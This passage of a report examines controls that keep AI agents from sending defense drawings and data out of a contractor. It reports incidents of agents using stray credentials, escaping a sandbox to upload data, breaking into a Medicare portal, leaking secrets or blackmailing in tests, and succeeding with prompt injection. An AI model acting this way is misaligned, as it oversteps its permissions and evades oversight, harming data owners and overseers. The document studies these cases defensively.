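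How much an agent loses from limited access depends on its work. An agent that sends drawing packages needs only a few folders and a known set of suppliers, so it loses little. An agent that researches materials on the web loses most of its value if it can't browse. A contractor can run the research agent on a separate machine without any protected files and keep the drawing agent off the web. Engineers who need both at once will find this annoying, but the inconvenience seems justified to keep drawings away from the open internet.

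### Who approves the list

Somebody still has to decide which folders and recipients an agent may use, but that takes far fewer decisions than approving every package. A contractor with thirty suppliers has thirty entries to consider, compared with several hundred packages a day at a busy company. The person responsible can spend an afternoon on each entry, calling the export staff and checking who works at the supplier.

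However, a manager who wrongly lists a supplier exposes every package until somebody notices, while a reviewer who wrongly approves a package exposes only that one. Each entry on the list should therefore have an expiry date and a named owner. The agent must not be able to edit the list, and SpruceID recommends cryptographically signing such policies, which would let the gateway reject an altered one. SpruceID also suggests that another agent could grant extra access. That is harder to accept here, because an agent steered by a hidden instruction might persuade the second agent with a well-written request.

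### The drawing package on a permitted route

Even with all of these controls, the sensor data would still go out. The agent would have its own identity, a thirty-minute token, access to the bracket folder and one permitted destination. It would collect the twelve drawings, and the gateway would approve the transfer after confirming the shop's account and the expected markings. The log would be complete and the chain intact.

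The controls do stop the other versions. The agent can't open the sensor folder, whether a hidden instruction or a missing reference leads it there, and it can't reach a public sharing site when the portal rejects the package. They also limit the damage in the original version, because the data goes to one approved shop rather than to the internet. But the agent can still send forbidden content through a permitted route. Tidwell makes a similar point about standard data loss prevention software, which he thinks can't stop an agent that believes it is doing its job correctly.

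A contractor could narrow the gap by creating a release folder for each supplier and letting the agent send files only from that folder. Someone who knows the pod would check each drawing once before adding it. She might recognize the sensor's outline in the twelfth drawing, but she could still miss it, and she would have to check every new revision.

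## How often agents move data they should not

The reported case closest to the one in dispute is an allegation, and the company involved denies it. On October 29, 2026, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that an Accenture contractor had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent allegedly ran on NIPRNet for two months and appears to have sent login credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. The Next Web repeated these claims in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) but has not verified them independently.

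Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, but it has not said who carried it out. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the company also left unclear whether it denies that the connection and data transfer happened. The Pentagon does not comment on the status of its networks.

### If the Accenture allegation is true

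According to the sources, the contractor gave the agent the contractor's own login so it could write code and set up cloud servers. The login had administrative access and let the agent bypass the normal login controls. The agent saved its code in a system that holds CUI and that several intelligence agencies use.

Requiring human approval for every transfer would probably not have helped. An approval gate holds requests only from agents connected to it, and this agent was apparently controlled only through a personal account. If it did ask for approval before running a command, it asked the contractor, who had already given it everything. A threshold scheme has the same gap, because an unregistered agent has no score.

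Limits on what agents can reach work better here, although they allegedly failed too. NIPRNet is supposed to have heavy security, yet the agent allegedly reached the internet. A system that allowed connections only to listed addresses would have blocked the outside website, unless the site was listed because programmers there had a legitimate use for it. It would also have blocked Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code can't work without access to a model. This would not have helped if Claude Code ran on the contractor's own laptop, which connected to the Pentagon's system only through a login. In that case, the system would have had to refuse the laptop's connection.

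The agent's ordinary work may have been a larger disclosure than the credentials, which the coverage focuses on. An agent's model receives whatever the agent reads, so two months of routine coding could have moved a good deal of CUI out of the Pentagon's system even if the website received nothing.

Nobody has established why the agent sent the credentials. NIST had flagged the website as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials, but no public evidence shows that anyone exploited it in this case, according to IBTimes UK. The agent may simply have filled in a form with a password field.

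Stolen credentials are worse than most stolen files because whoever has them can use them to steal more. An administrator can change a stolen password in minutes, but nobody can take back a stolen network map. Matt Triner, founder of the consultancy Hunter Strategy, said such a map could help an attacker identify important assets and understand how systems connect. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and differently if someone later moved it to a classified one without adequate review. The reporting has not established that anyone reached the classified networks SIPRNet or JWICS.

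The Pentagon had excluded Claude from its supply chain in March, so an authorized version of this setup was probably unavailable. An engineer who likes a tool but can't get it officially will be tempted to use a personal account. There is no evidence that this was the motive here, but the temptation is a reason for contractors to offer an approved agent as well as forbid the others.

The sources also claim that Accenture did not report the incident at first, although nobody has publicly established that the 72-hour reporting duty applied. If the sources are right, official incident reports are a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen.

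### Agents that work around obstacles

Several of the better-documented incidents began when an agent met an obstacle. In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted data but did not move any. By the founder's account in NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), the agent met mismatched credentials, looked for another credential, and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. The token was created only for adding and removing web domains, but it had full permissions. The deletion took nine seconds. The backups were in the same storage volume, and the newest copy the company could recover was three months old, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

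The agent's use of the credential matters more to a defense contractor than the deletion, because an agent that will use any key it finds can also use one that opens a file-sharing account. The agent broke PocketOS's explicit rules against such commands.

TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* describes internal tests at Anthropic in which an agent sent data outside the test environment. The agent had to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy didn't work, so it went to the real State Department site. Between May and August, the tests produced 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. Anthropic explained that agents may look for another route when they meet an obstacle, especially if their instructions are ambiguous.

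OpenAI describes an incident even closer to the kind of transfer that would worry a contractor. One of its models was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public GitHub repository. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then uploaded the results.

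The benchmark's instructions were ordinary documentation that contradicted the user, not a planted attack. A contractor's files contain a lot of similar text, such as a cover sheet asking readers to send comments to a supplier. A person asked to approve the upload would have found the decision easy, because the data was going to GitHub instead of Slack. But the model got out through a hole in the sandbox, so the request would never have reached an approval gate on the normal upload tool.

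An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. Without an account or password, it got the portal's server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. The information it reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

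The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards, and it took data in instead of sending any out, so it is an imperfect match for a contractor's drawing agent. The case is better evidence of how long an incident can stay hidden. The breach happened on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, and the company emailed the government on September 10, 83 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not detected the breach itself, and that the prime minister said the investigation would examine why.

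### Two counts from hacking tests

Tests of agents can give a rate because the tester knows how many runs there were. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned actions online in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the five other models took none in their combined 44 runs.

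Some of these actions were data transfers. An agent sent messages and files to real people through an online file-transfer service, trying to get them or their coding tools to run malicious code. AISI didn't notice until three days after the behavior began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

The conditions were very different from those at a contractor. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not specifically forbidden the agents to use the open internet against outsiders. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions, though some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

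The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the 8.2% figure is weaker evidence than it would be from 122 independent runs. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behavior is in other settings.

Anthropic reviewed a much larger sample, 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet from a supposedly sealed environment and got into a real organization's systems (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). That is about one in 47,000 runs, compared with one in 12 at AISI.

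Differences in internet access probably explain most of this gap. AISI gave its agents access on purpose, while Anthropic's models were supposed to have none and got out because an environment provided by an outside firm, Irregular, was misconfigured. The 141,006 runs presumably include many in which the agent had no way to reach anybody, and a fair denominator would exclude them. The two organizations also counted different events, since AISI's total includes messages left on GitHub and Anthropic's covers only break-ins.

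The three Claude models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified the systems as real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, then went back to treating everything as a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Fortune (2026) reports that the models broke in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Three incidents are too few to establish that newer models are better at stopping when they should.

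### Tests of leaking and prompt injection

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would leak a company's secrets on purpose. It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them send emails without approval. In one experiment, the model's goal was to advance American interests, but the company then adopted a more global strategy. The model was then asked for secret blueprints by someone at another company who claimed to share its original goal.

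In the experiments, models from every developer resorted to harmful insider behavior, such as blackmail or leaking to competitors, in at least some cases. When the researchers removed the conflict between the model's goal and the company's strategy, almost all the models stopped leaking the blueprints. Two of Google's Gemini models still leaked them, but less often.

These results show that models can leak deliberately, but the researchers built the scenarios to leave few other ways of reaching the goal. An agent that assembles bracket drawings has no comparable conflict. The models tested are also well over a year old. A low rate in an experiment may partly reflect models recognizing that they are being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55.1% of the runs where it had written that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it had written that it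 was a test.

How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document it published with the model in February 2026, reports that no attacks worked in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. An attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Anthropic has released several models since, so these figures are dated.

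The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 98% of the time (1 − 0.822²⁰). The measured rate after 200 attempts was much lower, so attacks seem to fail almost every time in some situations and succeed quickly in others. The number of attempts still matters to a contractor, because a stranger who can email the agent every day gets hundreds, while a supplier who sends one doctored quotation gets one.

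All these percentages apply only when somebody is attacking. To estimate how often its agents would disclose data, a contractor would also need to know how many hostile documents they read. If, to use invented figures, one document in 5,000 contained a hidden instruction and one in 20 of those instructions worked, an agent would follow a hostile instruction once in every 100,000 documents. Laboratories can measure how often hidden instructions work, but how often they appear depends on who wants the contractor's data.

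### People as the comparison

People also put data where it doesn't belong, so an agent's record should be compared with that of the employee who would otherwise send the file. In the best-known recent example, first reported by Politico, the acting director of CISA uploaded sensitive but unclassified contracting documents to ChatGPT. ClearanceJobs reported that the official had asked for permission to experiment with a public AI tool and that existing security controls flagged the material. ChatGPT isn't approved for employees of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, which has its own chatbot.

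Ensar Seker, chief information security officer at SOCRadar, told ClearanceJobs that the problem at CISA was "an exception granted", not a lack of tools or awareness. The Accenture allegation also involves a person with privileged access who chose to connect government information to an outside AI service. At CISA, though, automated monitoring flagged the material.

More ordinary lapses can expose much more data. IBTimes UK, citing Reuters, reports that the FBI removed a contractor in October after a failure to install a security patch exposed sensitive information about thousands of its employees. The Medicare incident also looks small beside some earlier Australian breaches that Cyprus Mail lists, such as the 2022 breach of the health insurer Medibank, which compromised the data of about 9.7 million people. These comparisons show the size of the damage, but they can't show whether agents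 or people make more mistakes per file, because people have had far more time and access.

The number of bad transfers also depends on volume. Suppose an employee sends one package in 2,000 to the wrong place and handles ten a day, while an agent has half that error rate and handles 200 a day. The employee makes a bad transfer about every 200 working days and the agent about every 20. If the company needs to send 200 packages a day, the agent is still the better choice, because the twenty employees needed to send them would make a bad transfer about every ten days. But if most of the extra packages are sent only because sending them has become easy, the agent is the worse choice.

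### Why contractors have no rate yet

IT Brew cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident with consequences such as data exposure. Surveys like this measure the share of companies affected, not the share of transfers that go wrong. If every company faced the same risk, 65% would correspond to an average of about one incident each. That would be roughly one incident in 1,000 actions if each company's agents took 1,000 actions, or one in a million if they took a million.

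OpenAI's disclosures have the opposite problem, because the number of runs is very large but the count of incidents is unfinished. The company found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of evaluation and training runs. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that on September 25 the company said it had notified dozens of third parties. The models' activity included bypassing access controls, using credentials that others had left exposed, and posting material on public wiki pages. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations, and about 50 petabytes of data were under review, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Dividing 100 organizations by billions of runs would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because models may have affected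 one organization many times and many runs may have had no chance of affecting anybody.

| Source | What it counts | Out of how many |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned internet actions | 122 runs |
| Help Net Security, on Anthropic's review | 3 break-ins | 141,006 runs |
| IT Brew, on the Cloud Security Alliance survey | Companies with at least one incident (65%) | Companies surveyed |
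| Free Press Journal, on OpenAI's review | More than 100 organizations notified | No matching total |
| Constantin, on Accenture | 1 alleged case | None |
| NDTV, on PocketOS | 1 deletion | None |
| ClearanceJobs, on CISA | 1 upload by a person | None |

The two rows with a usable number of runs come from hacking tests, and neither test involved an agent sending routine files to approved recipients. To calculate its own rate, a contractor would need to know how many outgoing transfers its agents made and how many of those were forbidden. A company with good logs can easily count the transfers.

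Finding the forbidden transfers is much harder. People noticed most of the incidents above because of something conspicuous, such as a missing database or traffic through Tor. Sending the twelfth drawing would leave no such sign, because it has an ordinary name and goes to an approved shop. Incident reports are therefore likely to miss the error that a drawing agent is most likely to make.

A contractor could estimate its own rate by having someone who knows the parts open every file in a random sample of packages from its logs. If all 3,000 packages in a sample were clean, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. At ten minutes a package, the check would take 500 hours of an expert's time, which a large prime contractor could afford but a machine shop could not. The company would also need to check a sample of packages sent by people to know whether the agent is any worse. Both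 estimates will be too low if the expert overlooks bad files.

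## How well human approvers catch bad transfers

In three experiments from 2026, participants let through between a quarter and three-fifths of the requests they should have stopped. None of the experiments involved staff with security clearances or defense data, so a contractor can use these figures only as a rough guide to how many forbidden transfers its own reviewers would stop.

### What the approver sees

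*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation close to the drawing package. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the agent built the report from.

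The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, about requests involving email, cloud documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. Each participant saw one of four prompts:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- A more detailed prompt added the exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient.
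- The full log added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order.
- The consequence prompt contained the same facts as the full log, but joined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do. In the example, it said that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The participant still had to judge whether the user had allowed that.

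| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the requests they should have refused. The full log alone cut this to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information.

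The evidence for the consequence statement is much weaker. Hossain and colleagues estimate its advantage over the full log at 7.9 percentage points, after adjusting for task type and other differences. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the statement may add nothing. It did seem to save people about five seconds per decision, which is at least a reason to prefer it to the log.

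The consequence prompt may also have made people refuse slightly more legitimate requests. Participants who saw it approved 103 of 120, compared with 110 of 120 for those who saw the conventional prompt. The difference could be due to chance, but wrong refusals greatly affect the cost of review.

The consequence prompt did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these with each prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram might work better.

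The participants in the experiment always received correct statements, but a contractor's software could warn the approver about the twelfth drawing only if somebody had recorded its lineage.

### Approving every action or setting rules beforehand

Screening out routine requests is supposed to leave people more attention for the important ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

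One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. The remaining 35 set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with model screening and 39.6% for those with their own rules. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, participants with their own rules still blocked reliably less than those who reviewed every action, but not reliably less than those with model screening.

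The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so the 53.9% reflects their decisions rather than the model's. Although they had only 10 prompts to review instead of 18, they were no better at refusing the overreach actions. This is some evidence against the idea that fewer prompts lead to better decisions, though 18 prompts in a few minutes are probably too few to tire people anyway.

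Participants' own rules did badly mainly because they set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to make the decision during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about, or 67%. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Yan's data don't show why these participants approved so much. They may have used "never" for whatever worried them most and been more willing to accept the remaining prompts, but that can't be the full explanation, because the 39.6% already includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

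Every private-data action in Yan's simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the user's tasks, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A contractor's manager could make the same mistake by setting every doubtful kind of transfer to "ask", which feels cautious but makes the protection depend on the judgment of the person who answers.

Yan's figures may be too pessimistic in one respect, because some users would welcome a little overreach. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which is unlikely to do serious harm. An approver at a contractor isn't free to allow overreach with export-controlled data, and a clear prohibition might make her stricter.

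However, participants also approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. They were later prompted to approve 56 such actions, and they approved 24. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a contractor shouldn't rely on its approvers' own impression of how well they are doing.

### Checking and still missing the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants left 43 of the 71 silent faults in place. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

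In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory test, but often in a way that couldn't have found the fault, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In five cases, a participant's result exposed the fault, but the participant didn't recognize it.

An approver who opens the twelfth drawing could fail in the same way. They could carefully confirm the part number and look at the sensor's mounting points without recognizing them.

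The share of silent faults that programmers resolved rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results give some support for sending the drawing package to a sensor engineer instead of to whoever uses the agent most.

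Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing a fault takes extra time, so this doesn't prove that slower checking is better. But it suggests that an approver who decides in 16 seconds is unlikely to catch a subtle problem.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving a lot of them. Many agents ask for approval often enough that their users could develop it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. A single coding task can produce dozens of approval requests.

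For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

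Around three-quarters of the survey's respondents said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. An engineer who approves file edits without checking them may therefore still stop at a request to send drawings out of the company, but the survey did not test whether respondents act as they said.

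Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% user approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. If 95% of the requests were fine, approving 93% would be slightly too strict.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file mishandling in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, mostly because users had switched off the approval prompts. The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers fail. A contractor can keep engineers from switching off the prompts by running them centrally, but engineers can still click "approve" without reading.

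### Digital escorts

The Pentagon's cloud systems have already had a version of human approval in which the approver often couldn't judge the work. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the systems. Pentagon rules barred foreigners from accessing the data involved, which was unclassified but included material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft therefore put US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, between the engineers and the systems.

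When a system needed support, an engineer in China met on a video call with an escort, an American with a security clearance. The engineer sent commands, and the escort entered them, in principle after reviewing each one.

Many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell a repair from an attack. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and they earned barely more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that if someone ran a malicious script named "fix_servers.sh", the escorts would have no idea. He also thought such a script could disrupt only a limited set of systems.

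Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data, that escorts received specific training, and that an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests for safety. ProPublica didn't establish that any engineer had misused the arrangement. That is only mildly reassuring, since the escorts were the people best placed to notice misuse. The program ended in 2025, after nearly a decade.

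An escort's job was much like that of a person who approves an agent's actions. In both cases, a more capable party proposes an action and a cleared person allows it. The escort's clearance satisfied the rules on access but did not help the escort understand the command. A contractor could repeat the mistake by choosing an approver because she is a US person with the right clearance and some free time, even if she would not recognize a traced sensor.

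Even a skilled approver may get worse at the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it. An engineer who used to assemble drawing packages herself would know the folder's oddities, but she might no longer know them after two years of approving an agent's packages. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important decisions. Their position paper draws heavily on studies of other kinds of automation and doesn't test these remedies on people who approve transfers.

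### Reviewing 500 requests a day

One person would have enough time to review a busy contractor's outgoing requests. Reviewing 500 requests would take 2.3 hours at the conventional prompt's median of 16.3 seconds each, or 4.6 hours at the consequence prompt's median of 33.2 seconds.

Both totals are probably too low. A few slow decisions would raise the average above the median, and the volunteers made only 12 decisions each. Neither total includes time to open the files. If someone who knew the parts spent ten minutes on every package, 500 packages would take 83 hours, which is more than ten people could work in an eight-hour day.

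Reviewers may lose focus before they run out of time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. Turan applied this simulation to 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

In a model where the reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when she was sent every request. When she was sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though the rest ran without review. In this model, a reviewer who sees fewer requests can stop more dangerous actions, which is the main argument for letting agents handle routine transfers alone.

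The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. Suppose the attacker sends 50 harmless requests and then a malicious one. If the software sends 88% of the harmless requests to the reviewer, she has used up her capacity by the time the malicious one arrives, and approves it 40% of the time. If the software sends her only 26%, she is still fresh and refuses it, and the attacker needs about 100 harmless requests before the attack begins to work.

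Turan did not test any people, and the results follow directly from the assumed fatigue curve. Under that curve, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches her lowest reliability after 65 requests and never recovers, whereas real reviewers take breaks and go home. Nobody knows how many drawing packages a person can review well in a day, so a contractor would have to measure it.

### When review pays for itself

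A reviewer costs money through the time she takes and the good transfers she wrongly refuses. Review is worth having when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*.

On the left, *p* is the chance that a transfer is bad, *d* is the catch rate, and *L* is the loss when a bad transfer gets out. Their product is the average loss that review prevents per transfer. On the right, *c* is the cost of one review, *f* is the share of good transfers that the reviewer refuses, and *B* is the cost of each wrong refusal.

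Suppose a bad transfer costs $500,000, a wrong refusal costs $200 and reviewers cost $100 an hour. These dollar figures are invented, but the catch rates, refusals and times below come from Hossain and colleagues.

| | Conventional prompt | Consequence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (*d*) | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Review cost per transfer (*c*) | $0.45 | $0.92 |
| Good transfers refused (*f*) | 8.3% | 14.2% |
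| Average cost of wrong refusals (*f* × *B*) | $16.67 | $28.33 |
| Review breaks even when *p* is about | 1 in 13,100 | 1 in 13,000 |

With the conventional prompt, review costs about $17.12 per transfer and prevents an average of $225,000 in losses for each bad transfer that arrives for review. It therefore pays for itself if more than about 1 in 13,000 transfers is bad. The consequence prompt catches more bad transfers but also leads to more wrong refusals, which offset almost all of the gain.

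The two prompts have equal net savings only at the break-even point. If one transfer in 1,000 is bad, the consequence prompt saves about $350 per transfer after costs, and the conventional prompt saves about $208. If only one in 50,000 is bad, both lose money, and the consequence prompt loses more.

In this example, the reviewer's time costs less than a dollar per transfer, while wrong refusals cost $17 or more. Ten minutes of an expert's time would also cost about $17. If an expert who opened every file caught 90% of the bad transfers and wrongly refused only 2% of the good ones (again invented figures), her review would break even when about 1 in 22,000 transfers was bad. A contractor that hurries its reviewers may therefore lose more from their mistakes than it saves on their time.

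The answer depends heavily on *L*, the cost of a bad transfer, which is also the hardest value to estimate. If *L* is $5 million instead of $500,000, the break-even points move to about 1 in 130,000. The military would bear much of the harm from leaked sensor data, so a contractor that counts only its own losses will review too little.

The rule gives a very different result for transfers that are easy to reverse. If a bad copy between two internal folders costs $500 to clean up, the conventional prompt is worthwhile only when more than about one copy in 14 is bad. That is a good reason not to ask a person to approve all twelve copies to the staging folder.

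### When bad requests are rare

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but approvers may catch a smaller share of bad transfers when such transfers are rare. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were bad, as were 7 of the 18 in Yan's. Participants who saw a bad request every minute or two had good reason to stay suspicious.

Suppose a contractor's agents request 500 transfers a day and one in 10,000 is bad. The reviewer will see a bad request about once every 20 working days. If she wrongly refuses 8.3% of the good ones, she will refuse about 830 good transfers for every bad one she sees. Nearly all her refusals will be mistakes, and she will hear about them from the engineers who needed the transfers.

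Most people would respond by refusing less often. They would then wrongly refuse fewer good packages, but they would also catch a smaller share of the bad ones, because a bad package often looks no more suspicious than many good ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they call for experiments that vary the violation rate.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that suspicion fades quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

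Review can pass the cost test and still provide little protection. If the reviewer's catch rate fell to 10% and her wrong refusals fell to 1%, the conventional prompt would break even when about 1 in 20,000 transfers was bad, which looks better than before even though she would approve nine out of ten bad transfers.

A contractor could keep a reviewer alert by planting test packages that contain known errors, and set the transfer system to block them even if the reviewer approves them. The reviewer would see bad requests more often, and the company could measure what share she catches. About 100 tests would estimate that share to within roughly ten percentage points, provided she couldn't tell the tests from real packages and the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

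Feedback on the tests might help too. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Practice could explain some of that improvement.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each missed 24.2% of bad transfers and their mistakes were unrelated, 5.9% of them would get past both. The real share would be higher, because people tend to miss the same things.

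In Yan's results, participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of the overreach. Two reviewers would therefore both approve 16.3% of it if their mistakes were unrelated. But the approval rate ranged from 20.6% for a public post saying that the user was traveling to 88.2% for the call to the airport. Calculating the chance that both approve separately for each of the seven actions, then averaging, gives 20.3%. For the airport call alone, two reviewers would both approve about 78% of the time.

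A second reviewer helps least with the errors that are hardest to see. In the coding experiment, programmers resolved 8% of silent faults on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest. A second programmer of the same ability, working separately, would raise the 8% only to about 15%, but the 75% to 94%.

Even these figures hold only if the two people judge separately. Colleagues often have the same training and look at the same prompt, and each may relax because the other is checking. Two reviewers also refuse more good packages if either one can stop a package. If each wrongly refuses 14.2% of good ones, together they could refuse as many as 26%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

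For the drawing package, two bracket engineers would probably make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should come from the sensor team.

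## How well software recognizes a forbidden transfer

Preset limits and restricted connections both depend on software that can identify which data may leave. A program that checks only the recipient and the file name will pass the twelfth drawing, because both are acceptable. To catch the violation, it also needs a record of the drawing's sources. In the test closest to this problem, software with such a record caught about nine in ten violations, but it did much worse when part of the record was missing.

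### How lineage tracking works

A lineage tracker records each operation on a file and which other files went into it. Hossain and colleagues built one for the monitor behind their approval prompts. It logs what the agent's tools did and ignores the agent's description of those actions.

The basic rule is that a new file inherits the ancestry of every input. If *A*(*x*) is the set of sources behind file *x*, including *x* itself, and an agent builds file *z* from *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, then

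*A*(*z*) ⊇ *A*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*x*ₖ).

The ancestry of the new file, *z*, includes everything in the ancestries of its inputs. The rule is deliberately cautious, since *z* inherits a source even if the agent copied nothing from it.

Before a transfer, the monitor compares the data's ancestry with the restrictions on each source and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the record is incomplete. The contractor can block those transfers or pass them to a person with a note of what is missing.

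### The drawing package under a lineage check

Suppose the tracker was already running when the engineer traced the sensor, and the contractor had marked the 3D model as off limits to the machine shop.

| Step | Check of names and recipients | Lineage record |
|---|---|---|
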